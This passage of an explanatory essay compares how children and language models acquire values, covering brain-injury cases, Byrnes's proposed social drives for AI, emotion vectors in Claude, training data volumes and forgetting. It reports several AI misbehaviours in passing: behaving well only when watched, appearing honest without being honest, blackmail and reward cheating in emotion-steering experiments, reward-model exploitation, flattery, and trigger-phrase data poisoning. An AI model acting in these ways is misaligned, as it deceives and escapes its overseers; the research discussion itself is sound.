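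Training on demonstrations uses the same loss, so it doesn't mark examples as good or bad either. The people who chose the examples made that judgment, and the calculation would work equally well on a collection of insults. Reward training is the first stage with a positive or negative signal, and a negative advantage makes an answer less likely. A reward score can teach a model to favour or avoid something, much as a feeling does, but it has to come from a scorer that somebody else has trained.

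### Brain damage in early childhood

If people need feelings to learn values, children who can't learn normally from their feelings should grow up with unusual values, however well their parents explain the rules. The closest thing to a test of this comes from a small number of people whose prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead, was damaged early in life. Some regions of it seem to help people use past emotions to make decisions.

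*Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) retells the story of J.P., born in 1912. By the age of three he was wandering more than a mile from home without fear of getting lost, and scoldings and whippings from his father didn't change this. He was elaborately polite to adults, but other children heartily disliked him. He later stole cars for joyrides and couldn't hold a job for more than a few months. His intelligence was about average. A surgeon who operated on him in 1933 found that most or all of his right frontal lobe was missing and the left one was badly compressed.

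In 1999, neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults with similar lives. One had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other had had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had ordinary intelligence, stable homes and well-adjusted siblings, but both lied, stole, threatened people and showed no remorse. In a card game, they kept choosing decks that paid well at first but lost more in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat very slightly before they pick a risky card. These two didn't, although they responded normally to a sudden loud noise.

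Adults who suffer similar damage often make terrible decisions, but they usually still know the rules and can solve hypothetical social problems. The two young adults, however, reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level typical of ten-year-olds, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. Their injuries had apparently disrupted their ability to learn moral rules as well as to use them.

In their 2009 study, Anderson and colleagues included every suitable patient on their register, so they are less likely to have picked only striking cases. Seven people had suffered prefrontal damage between the prenatal period and the age of five. Six had severe social problems, and five of those six had broadly normal intelligence, as J.P. did. The seventh, a nine-year-old girl who had surgery at five, functioned fairly normally apart from occasional aggression towards her siblings. None of seven comparison patients,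 who had damage elsewhere in the brain, fitted J.P.'s profile.

A difference between five out of seven and none out of seven would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But five out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29 to 96 per cent, so the study doesn't establish how often such damage has this result. The psychologist who rated the patients also knew their histories and the purpose of the study. Two of the seven closely match the 1999 pair in sex, cause and age at injury, so the two studies probably share patients.

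Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, found that people with early damage to the ventromedial (lower middle) prefrontal cortex made more self-interested moral judgements. One patient told the researchers that it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*. Anderson also worked on this study, so some patients may appear in more than one study. Some independent support comes from doctors in Boston, who described two other adults with early prefrontal damage whose moral development had stopped at an immature stage, and from a 2004 review that counted nine new cases of childhood frontal injury since J.P.

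These cases fit the idea that people need emotional learning to acquire values, but they don't isolate its effect, because prefrontal damage also weakens planning and self-control. A boy who can't stop himself from stealing will have different friends and get different treatment at home, and that could distort his moral education even if he learned normally from his feelings.

Psychologists have studied punishment more directly in people with psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, deceit and disregard for others. In 1986, Joseph Newman and David Kosson had prisoners learn by trial and error when to respond and when to hold back. Prisoners with psychopathy made more penalized responses than other prisoners when other responses could earn a reward, but did just as well when the only aim was to avoid penalties. This seems to reflect trouble breaking off the pursuit of a reward more than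 a general inability to learn from punishment. The 1999 patients also differed from typical psychopaths in that their aggression was impulsive and their attempts to hide what they had done were almost childlike.

Unlike the two young adults, a language model can discuss a moral dilemma fluently without having had feelings to learn from, because text contains so many discussions of moral dilemmas. People may need early emotional learning to gain moral knowledge, but models don't. The patients with adult damage are a closer comparison, since they can explain a rule and then break it. But they learned the rules through decades of ordinary life and break them because of an injury, so they offer little guidance on how a model will behave.

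### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that feelings teach people to care about one another through a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, to which he attributes much of human social behaviour. The circuit responds to how another person seems to feel. Its effect depends on whether your brain currently treats that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you.

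| | Other person's thoughts are elsewhere | Other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: pleasure at their happiness, displeasure at their suffering | Approval Reward: pleasure at their liking or admiration, displeasure at their dislike |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure at their suffering | Provocation Reward: pleasure in picking a fight |

The theory predicts that the brother's tears will feel bad to the girl if her brain treats him as a friend. If he has just broken her toy and her brain treats him as an enemy for the moment, his tears may feel good. Her parent's anger is a loss of approval, which could teach her not to hit him even while she is enjoying her revenge.

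In this theory, a thought alone can trigger these rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a large spider. Evolution could give the brain a detector for spiders in view, but not for spiders that a person only knows are nearby. If only the sight of a spider felt bad, a person could stop the feeling by closing their eyes, even with the spider still there. The brain therefore has to generalise from spiders in view to thoughts of spiders, and send a real negative signal in both cases. Similarly, a person can feel bad about the illness of a friend on another continent, or feel pleased on realising that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. In ordinary reward training, by contrast, a model that writes out a thought about a suffering person gets no score until a reward model or another grader supplies one.

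Byrnes distinguishes these inborn drives from the desires that people learn through them. A desire forms when a thought comes just before a reward and so begins to seem good in itself. Someone can come to want world peace this way. If the thought stops predicting reward, the desire fades. A person's values therefore depend on feelings that continue throughout life, whereas a model keeps its trained tendencies after scoring stops.

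Sympathy also has less attractive effects. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant, people can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the person is fine, or starting to see the person as an enemy. Byrnes thinks approval is one reason people help as often as they do, because they enjoy imagining others admiring their compassion. Sympathy can even favour helping people against their will, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink. Approval usually prevents this by leading people to respect what others want.

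The theory explains a lot with one circuit, which is a reason for caution. Research on mice has identified hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and for mating, which shows that this part of the brain can drive social behaviour, but not that compassion and the wish for approval share a circuit.

### Could engineers build these drives into AI?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers giving AI something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but not the two rewards that concern enemies. He means a future AI that learns continuously through reinforcement, much as he thinks a brain does, rather than today's language models. He expects such a system to pursue its reward by default with no concern for anyone.

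The AI would first need concepts of human emotions that engineers could locate and label. It might have similar emotions of its own, or it might form the concepts by watching videos of people, and engineers would then search its internal activity for them. It would also need to apply the concepts to people, using detectors for faces and voices. Finally, the concepts would have to trigger reward. Videos could provide sympathy, but approval would need live conversation, because nobody in a video is thinking about the AI. The sympathy resembles the coupled drives in Yoshida and Man's simulations, in which agents shared food only if a partner's need counted partly as their own.

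A powerful system driven by sympathy alone would be dangerous. Its simplest goal would be to maximize people's pleasure, and Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval is supposed to counteract this by making the system take pride in honesty, helpfulness and respect for other people's wishes.

Byrnes worries that this could fail. The system might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also behave well only when it could get caught, and a system far more capable than people would have little to fear. But Byrnes notices that he avoids lying even when the other person wouldn't mind, which suggests that pride can work without fear of exposure. He concludes that such motives can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires them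 in the right way.

The two drives could also conflict. A system driven both to maximize pleasure and to respect social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit whatever gives it the most pleasure. Byrnes no longer thinks this is unavoidable, since a system with foresight could detect the drift and resist it. The system would still need a balance between the two drives, which nobody knows how to set.

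Byrnes's most useful warning for present training is that rewarding approval may not teach honesty. If a system gets a reward whenever a particular person approves of it, all the rewarded actions have that approval in common, but they needn't all be honest. Byrnes expects "coming across as honest" to be easier to learn than honesty, because it is more closely tied to how the person reacts. Training on annotators' preferences has the same weakness, since annotators can reward only the honesty they can recognise. Byrnes would therefore rather start from a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding, which he thinks can grow into pride in telling the truth. His favourite plan is to build a system with this temperament that studies the dangers of advanced AI and explains the options to people. He expects this to fail and prefers it only because the alternatives seem worse.

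### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Byrnes's idea of searching a model for emotion concepts is already practical in language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text. This left one vector for each emotion, which is a direction in the model's internal activity.

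The vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words. The vector for "sad" was active when a user wrote that their dog had died, without naming any emotion. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed as the researchers raised the dose from safe to dangerous and kept the rest of the sentence the same. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model has such representations because of pretraining. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing the frustration can help the model predict the text. Training on a text loss can therefore create detailed representations of feeling, even though the loss itself has no valence.

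The researchers then tested whether the vectors affected the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between 64 activities, presented in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and used its choices to calculate Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

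To test whether the vectors caused the preferences, the researchers added them while the model processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had chosen one activity over another half the time would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had correlated more strongly with preference also had larger effects (r = 0.85).

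This is good evidence that the vectors influence choices, but weaker evidence that they work like moods. The researchers added each vector to the words that named an activity, which may have made the activity look more attractive without affecting anything else. The model also only stated its preferences and didn't have to carry out any of the activities. Other experiments in the same work did find effects on behaviour, including how often the model used blackmail or cheated to get a reward.

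Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply subjective experience. They found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, which may belong to the user, someone in a story or the assistant character that the model enacts. The model has access to earlier parts of the conversation, so it can keep track of a character's feelings without maintaining a lasting emotional state itself.

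### Why the vectors do not teach

During a conversation, the model computes a new emotion vector from its input, and the vector changes the probabilities of the next words. This may change how a painful conversation goes, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

The vectors are active during reward training too, but the advantage, which is calculated from the scores, determines whether an answer becomes more or less likely. If "desperate" is strongly active while the model writes an answer that scores well above average, training still makes that answer more likely.

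Emotion vectors can still affect training indirectly. They influence which answers the model writes, and only those answers get scores. They also influence how much each weight changes, because backpropagation multiplies each neuron's correction by the activity coming into it. Weights that carry a strongly active emotion pattern can change more than they would if that pattern were inactive. If cheating while the "desperate" vector was active scored well, reward training could strengthen the link between the two, though the score would still set the direction of the change.

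In animals, the same signal may both prompt immediate behaviour and teach. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) argues that brief bursts of dopamine do both. The girl's distress at her brother's tears could similarly restrain her now and change how she acts later. A model's representation of distress affects only its current behaviour, unless a separate score happens to match it.

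Developers could make the activity of an emotion vector part of the reward. The model would then learn from something like its own reaction. But it could get that reward by making the "blissful" vector more active regardless of what happened to anyone, much as a person can escape the pain of sympathy by looking away.

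## How does one lifetime of experience compare with a training corpus?

The girl may learn something lasting from one afternoon with her brother, while a language model rarely learns much from any single example but trains on an enormous number of them. This gap in quantity is the most familiar difference between human and machine learning, though its size depends heavily on what one counts.

### Counting the words

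Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, or around 27,000 words a day. At that rate, the child would reach 100 million at about ten. The estimate is a round figure, and families differ a great deal.

The companies behind the strongest models generally don't publish how much text they used. The newest detailed account is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so a childhood of 100 million words comes to roughly 133 million tokens. The model was therefore trained on about 180,000 childhoods' worth of text. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026)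 cites 36 trillion for Alibaba's older Qwen3.

| Training text | Tokens | Childhoods of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 270,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | over 32 trillion | over 240,000 |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 180,000 |
| Beam, without repeats | 13.7 trillion | 100,000 |
| Beam, English web pages only, without repeats | 5.5 trillion | 41,000 |

At ten million words a year, a child would need about 1.8 million years to hear everything in Beam's training run. The last row is probably the fairest comparison, because more than a third of Beam's training text is computer code, which young children don't hear. Even by that comparison, the model gets tens of thousands of times as many words as the child.

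### What the word count leaves out

Children learn from sight as well as words. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of training on text alone, has popularised a rough calculation of how much visual data they receive. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If her optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, she has received about 115 terabytes through her eyes. Beam's training text, at around four bytes per token, comes to 95 terabytes, so by this measure the child has received slightly more data.

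The calculation shows that a word count captures little of a child's experience, but raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn because much of the visual input is repetitive. A nursery wall, for example, looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also learn to talk and to tell right from wrong, so the volume of visual data can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

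A child has some control over what she experiences, and this may matter more. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else it could do. She switches between these by herself, and if she finds the toy too easy, she puts it down. Engineers make the equivalent choices for a language model. Reflection AI gathered several million practice tasks for Beam's reward training and kept nearly a million, discarding those too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

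She also starts with an inherited prior, which in statistics means what a learner assumes before seeing any data. A learner with a good prior needs much less data. For example, if a learner has to find the right rule among 1,024 candidates and each example eliminates half of those that remain, it needs ten examples. If inheritance has already eliminated all but eight candidates, it needs three.

The human genome supplies a compact prior of this sort. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes. Beam's 501 billion weights take up about a terabyte at two bytes each, 1,300 times as much, so the genome can't contain anything like a finished set of trained weights. It can build drives, reflexes and a brain that learns some things more easily than others, and it can also make learning easier in less obvious ways. Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that babies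 benefit from being short-sighted and from having muscles that move together, because both reduce how much they have to sort out at once.

One proposal is to give machines a counterpart to human inheritance, using an evolution-like outer loop to adjust the learner's starting state. This is a plan for future systems, not a result. Inheritance may matter even more for values than for language, because a child doesn't need 100 million words to learn that pain is bad.

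### Counting the feedback

Feedback is harder to count than words. The best-known figures for parents come from Betty Hart and Todd Risley, who recorded 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. In *The Early Catastrophe* (2003), they reported that children of professional parents heard about 32 encouragements and 5 prohibitions an hour, while children in families on welfare heard about 5 encouragements and 11 prohibitions. At 100 waking hours a week, those rates add up to between 330,000 and 770,000 reactions by the age of four. Only six of the families were on welfare, and an hour with a researcher in the room may not be typical, so these totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. They also leave out hugs, frowns and the reactions of other children.

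Reflection AI counted more than 80 million task attempts in Beam's main reinforcement learning jobs, and over 100 million including trial runs and a final merging stage. That is one or two hundred times what the toddler gets, a much smaller gap than the one for words.

Most of those attempts had little to do with values, because they were exercises in programming, mathematics and similar work, where the reward depended on whether the answer was right. For conversation, Reflection AI collected human judgements on 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks, with five annotators for each pair of replies. At one pair per prompt, that is at most 1,500 comparisons every two weeks, or 39,000 a year, so by this count the model has had far less human feedback than the toddler.

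Reflection AI supplemented its human judgements with an automated judge, which it regularly adjusted to match the annotators. The judge did well on average, predicting that people would prefer Beam's replies to a rival model's 56.5 per cent of the time, when the measured figure was 56.3. But in an early version of the training, the model learned to exploit its reward model, and its conversational scores rose and then collapsed. Reflection AI treats fresh human judgements as its main defence against this, so it relies on a few thousand of them to keep a very large number of automated ones accurate.

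The individual learning events differ too. In one of Beam's exercises, a reply had to satisfy about 22 requirements on average. It scored 1 if it met them all and 0 otherwise, with no indication of which ones it had missed. A parent who says "Don't hit him, he's smaller than you" both identifies the mistake and gives a reason.

### What do models learn from a child's worth of text?

Training models on less text is one way to test how much the quantity matters. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Its 2026 rules, according to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), allow a dataset of either 10 million or 100 million words, and models can train on up to ten times that many words in total, counting repeats. Children hear each sentence only once, as Bazin and colleagues point out, although they may remember it.

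BabyLM's training text only roughly matches what a child would hear. The 100-million-word set contains 29 million words of transcribed conversations with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million of simplified Wikipedia, and most of the rest is adult conversation (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). For 2026, BabyLM offers "detoxified" versions of its data, so models trained on them presumably miss much of the swearing and cruelty that children overhear.

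The main grammar test checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score roughly 90 per cent. Much of the learning therefore happens within the first 10 million words, about as many as a child hears in a year.

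Models do worse on harder grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can" and leave "is" in place. Models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on such questions, and more text didn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute the theory that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. The results don't confirm the theory either, since a different kind of model might succeed with the same text.

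Small models are also weak in areas closer to values. Models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, they scored within a few points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also don't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, equivalent to the words in 20 to 40 childhoods.

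Perhaps the small models lack a teacher. In 2025, BabyLM added a track in which a larger model could respond to what the small one wrote. In the winning entry, the small model continued stories and the larger one scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 37.6 across all the tests, compared with 43.5 for the best model that had only read text. The two models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of teaching, but Charpentier and colleagues accept that interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary pretraining. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning inspired by child development wasn't enough either.

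A 2024 experiment added sight. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1 per cent of his waking life. The model learned to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Later work has followed infants' recorded speech day by day.

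The video model shows that a learner can pick up the names of common objects from a small part of one child's life, without any inborn knowledge of language. It doesn't show that the boy learned them in the same way, and learning the names of objects is very different from learning values such as sharing. BabyLM's tests cover language, reading and general knowledge, but not what a model prefers or approves of. Any conclusion about how much data a learner needs to acquire values is therefore a guess from related evidence.

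### A few teachers or billions of pages

Training a small model on speech addressed to children instead of other text makes surprisingly little difference. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same grammar score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. They suggest that children may respond to something a transcript doesn't convey, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

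If that matters for grammar, it should matter more for values. When the girl's mother tells her to share, the girl knows who is talking. She knows whether her mother shares, whether her mother keeps promises, and what happened the last time she refused. She will also see her mother again tomorrow. She can learn more from a small amount of experience because each new event adds to what she knows about the same few people.

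Beam's developers started with 245 billion web pages. Many pages don't identify their author, and hardly any show whether the author followed their own advice. The pages also contradict one another, and the text loss doesn't reward a model for resolving the disagreements. Suppose 70 per cent of writers think it is forgivable to steal bread for a hungry family and 30 per cent don't. If a model predicts the two opinions with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its average loss is 0.61. If it assigns 0.99 to the majority opinion and 0.01 to the other, the loss rises to 1.39. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for strongly favouring one opinion when writers disagree.

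Training on text prediction rewards the model for working out who is writing. If the phrase "the law is the law" appears in 20 per cent of texts by the strict writers and 2 per cent of texts by the others, seeing it raises the probability that the writer is strict from 30 to 81 per cent, and a good predictor will switch its answer. The child may also learn to predict what different people think, but she isn't graded on matching the proportions in the population, and she has to decide for herself whether to take the bread.

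Learning from one position in society also has disadvantages. A child may mistake her family's customs, such as a ban on cousin marriage, for universal rules, while a model can learn where the rules differ. But even a corpus with many authors reflects the choices of the people who filter it. Beam's developers used automated judges to rate the quality of sample pages and chose filters based on those ratings, so the result reflects the developers' idea of a good page.

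### When one event is enough

People can change their minds about someone because of a single betrayal. A woman who discovers that her business partner has been stealing from her may never trust him again, despite his ten years of honest bookkeeping, and she may be slower to trust other people.

Pretraining makes this kind of change difficult. Beam's software processed about 50 million tokens in each step and took roughly 470,000 steps. A betrayal described in 1,000 tokens makes up one fifty-thousandth of one step, and the rest of the batch affects the same weights. Surprise adds little, because a word to which the model assigned almost no probability has at most twice the effect of a word to which it assigned a 50% probability.

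Brains seem more flexible about this, since Burke and colleagues' mice learned more from each reward when rewards were rare. The woman can also reinterpret years of memories at once in light of the theft. She may realise that her partner helped with the accounts to keep her from looking at them.

Reward training has its own difficulty with rare things, which Reflection AI measured. Let π be the share of a model's answers that show some habit, and g the amount by which the habit's score exceeds the alternatives. The log-odds of the habit then change at a rate proportional to

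g × π × (1 − π)

π(1 − π) is 0.25 for a habit that appears in half the answers and 0.0099 for one that appears in 1 per cent, so the rare habit initially grows about 25 times more slowly even if its score is just as good. If the model never does something, reward training can't reinforce it. For example, Reflection AI wanted Beam to say so when it didn't know an answer, but the model hardly ever did, so the developers first had to train it on examples, about two-thirds of which were admissions of ignorance. The formula also correctly predicted whether certain bad habits would spread or die out under different rewards.

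Rare text can still have a large effect if it is distinctive and recurs. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed as the models and their training sets grew. But the effect took hundreds of documents and appeared only with the trigger, whereas the woman's distrust came from one event and may spread to people who have nothing in common with her partner. Whether a single event could change a model's values that broadly is an open question.

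### One set of values or several?

To some extent, a model fresh from pretraining has many sets of values, while a child ends up with one. But people aren't perfectly consistent either. Someone may be scrupulous with friends and ruthless at work, though they remember acting both ways and have to live with the consequences.

The evidence on models is mostly indirect. Shah and colleagues note that researchers usually compare models with the average person, which hides the differences between people. Some researchers have tried to capture those differences by asking a model to answer as various individuals, with conflicting results. Even a model that does this well may behave in one consistent way when it isn't asked to play a role.

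The corpus has no single position, so developers use post-training to try to create that steadiness. They select one character from the many that a model can imitate and give it priorities. Reflection AI, for example, ranks Beam's principles in three tiers. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no instruction should override them. Accuracy and following instructions come next, and general helpfulness comes last.

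Preference datasets also remove some of the disagreement between annotators. For each comparison of two replies, Reflection AI averaged the ratings of the three annotators who agreed most closely and ignored the other two. If three people like a blunt reply and two find it cruel, the label can come entirely from the three who like it. By contrast, a child whose parents disagree about bluntness hears both views and knows which parent holds each.

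Reflection AI ran one test of whether Beam had become a single model. The company had trained two experts, one for reasoning and technical work and the other for conversation, safety and honesty about what it knows, and then trained a final model to imitate both. The developers worried about "split-braining", in which the final model would act like one expert or the other depending on how a prompt looked. When they hid difficult reasoning problems inside casual conversations, the model still reasoned well. But models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the conversational expert.

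In that case, training from two sources was measured and found to remain partly separate. The result concerns reasoning and formatting, so it doesn't show that a model's honesty or kindness would split similarly. The same method could test that, for example by checking whether a model that admits its ignorance in conversation also does so halfway through a long programming task.

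## What changes when learning never stops?

A boy who tells his mother the truth but lies to his teacher will probably get caught eventually, and he may behave differently afterwards. A deployed model with a similar inconsistency keeps it for as long as people use that version, because its conversations don't change its weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies do collect feedback and train new versions on it, but according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), they make these updates centrally, every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation.

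A child also lives through events in a single order, so what she learned at three affects how she understands what happens at four. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so a model may process an essay on war crimes before a nursery rhyme. Order matters mainly between stages of training, since demonstrations and rewards come after the text. Shuffling makes it easier to split the work between many computers, and it also prevents the forgetting that occurs in any network when it learns one thing after another.

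### How new lessons overwrite old ones

Suppose a tiny network outputs how cautious to be when somebody asks about a medicine. Its two inputs, each 0 or 1, are whether the message mentions a medicine and whether the writer seems distressed. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The output should be 1 when a distressed person asks about a medicine and 0 when a calm person does. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent trains on one kind of message until the error is gone, then moves on to the other.

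| Latest training | Medicine weight | Distress weight | Caution with a distressed person | Caution with a calm person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed people | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calm people | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distressed people again | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Calm people again | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Training on the harmless calm messages halved the network's caution with distressed people, because both kinds of message use the medicine weight. The network can learn to handle both, since weights of 0 and 1 would give the right answer every time. Alternating between the two kinds of message moves the weights closer to those values, and the remaining error halves with each round. If training had stopped after the second row, the network's caution with distressed people would have stayed halved.

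In a large network, new training can wipe out an old skill almost completely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw it in toy networks more than 35 years ago and that it still happens in language models. There is some evidence that larger models forget more. Shuffling the training data avoids the problem by mixing old and new examples in every batch.

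People forget too, but usually gradually. A common explanation is that the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores new events quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so Tuesday's memory doesn't overwrite Monday's. The neocortex changes slowly and holds most of a person's general knowledge. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus replays recent events, which probably helps the neocortex absorb them a little at a time. Dupoux and colleagues point out that sleep suits this replay because the brain blocks movement and most sensory input while its learning systems stay active.

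### A thousand days of speech

In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network can learn from one child's life in the order the child lived it. Their group at Princeton put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day during the children's first thousand days. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) puts the total at about 1.18 million hours. The researchers have so far built models for eight children, using recordings from 495 to 990 days per child. Software picked out and transcribed the speech near each child, producing between 6 and 27 million words per child.

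Each child got a separate model, which started with random weights and no knowledge of English. One part of the model learned to sort each fiftieth of a second of sound into one of 512 types. The other learned to predict the next type. The model received the speech in daily portions, which grew from two hours to eight by the age of 14 months to imitate the longer waking hours of older babies.

A girl whom the researchers call Coral heard roughly 10 million words a year, but a model trained on that speech learned very few words when it went through each day's speech once, and it still learned poorly with up to five passes. The researchers then added replay, so that after each day's speech the model also went over a sample of speech from earlier days, favoring recent ones. It learned well when the day's speech and the replay together came to about 25 to 30 exposures, and further exposures helped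 very little.

With replay, the eight models learned to distinguish an average of 37.5 of the 39 speech sounds of English. They also learned words at about the same ages as the children, judging by a standard checklist that parents filled in every month. On average, a model reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of its child. When trained on only 30 per cent of the daily recordings, Coral's model learned 80 of the 649 words on the list, and with 10 per cent it learned none.

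The close match in timing is less impressive than it looks because the researchers adjusted three settings for each child. They chose two of these using the ages at which the child knew 50 words and half the list, so a model could hardly miss those ages by much. The test for learning a word also differed between children and models. Parents reported whether their child understood the word, whereas a model only had to predict its sounds confidently on at least 15 occasions. A model could do this for "dog" without connecting the word to an animal. The speech was also unusually clear because the researchers had a synthetic voice read the transcripts to remove background noise.

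The replay is hard to compare with sleep. At eight hours of speech a day and 25 exposures, the model would have to replay 192 hours every night. Brains can replay events faster than they happened, but nobody has shown that babies rehearse everything they hear two dozen times. More exposures also meant more practice, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of protecting old learning from the benefit of repetition.

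The study shows that gradient descent can work on one life in its original order if the learner rehearses. It is about speech, though, and did not measure what the children or the models liked or thought was wrong. If brains rehearse values in a similar way, one event could have the effect of many. The girl who hit her brother might replay the quarrel many times, giving it more influence than a few minutes of experience would otherwise have. This is only a guess, but it would help explain how people can learn so much from a single betrayal.

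### When the rewards stop

A child who gets a sweet for tidying her room may stop tidying when the sweets run out. Psychologists call this extinction. In the Rescorla–Wagner formula, with a learning rate of 0.1, an animal that expects 1 unit of reward but stops getting it expects 0.9 units after the first missed reward, 0.81 after the second and 0.35 after the tenth.

Extinction doesn't simply erase the earlier learning. A rat that has stopped pressing a lever may start again after a break or in a different cage, which suggests that it has learned that pressing no longer brings a reward here, but still retains what it learned before. Extinction is also much clearer for actions performed for a reward than for likings. As the experiments on evaluative conditioning showed, people often go on liking something long after it stops appearing with pleasant pictures.

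A fixed model can't go through extinction because its weights don't change when a reward is missing. If training made a model flatter people, the model will still flatter them after a million conversations in which flattery achieved nothing. It may stop within one conversation if the user complains, but the next conversation starts with the same habit.

Even during training, removing the reward wouldn't make a habit fade as it does in animals. Suppose a model gives a flattering reply 80 per cent of the time and a plain one 20 per cent, and the reward model starts giving both a reward of zero. If the software compares each reply's reward with its group's average, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. If it still uses a baseline of 1, every reply gets an advantage of −1, but the effects cancel out on average. Training lowers the flattering reply's score four times as often, but by a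 quarter as much each time, because each change is proportional to 1 minus the reply's probability, which is 0.2 for the flattering reply and 0.8 for the plain one. The habit will drift only by chance, or because of the penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point.

Parents don't always need to punish a habit to end it. A child may stop tidying, for example, because it takes effort and she has other things she would rather do. Nothing similar discourages a habit in a model unless someone adds it to the reward, so developers have to score flattery below the alternatives to get rid of it.

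### Choosing what to learn from

People's values partly determine what they experience next. A woman who dislikes dogs crosses the road to avoid them, so she rarely meets a friendly one that could change her mind. Someone who enjoys helping may volunteer at a shelter and make friends with people who admire generosity. Over the years, small differences between people can grow as they choose their company, work and reading.

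Russell Fazio and colleagues studied this loop with a computer game in which players decided which cartoon beans to eat. Some beans added points and others took points away, but a player who declined a bean learned nothing about it. Players ended up knowing the bad beans better than the good ones, because they discovered their mistake when they ate a bad bean they had thought was good, but not when they avoided a good bean they had thought was bad. The game was short and the beans were invented, but the woman's dislike of dogs can persist in the same way.

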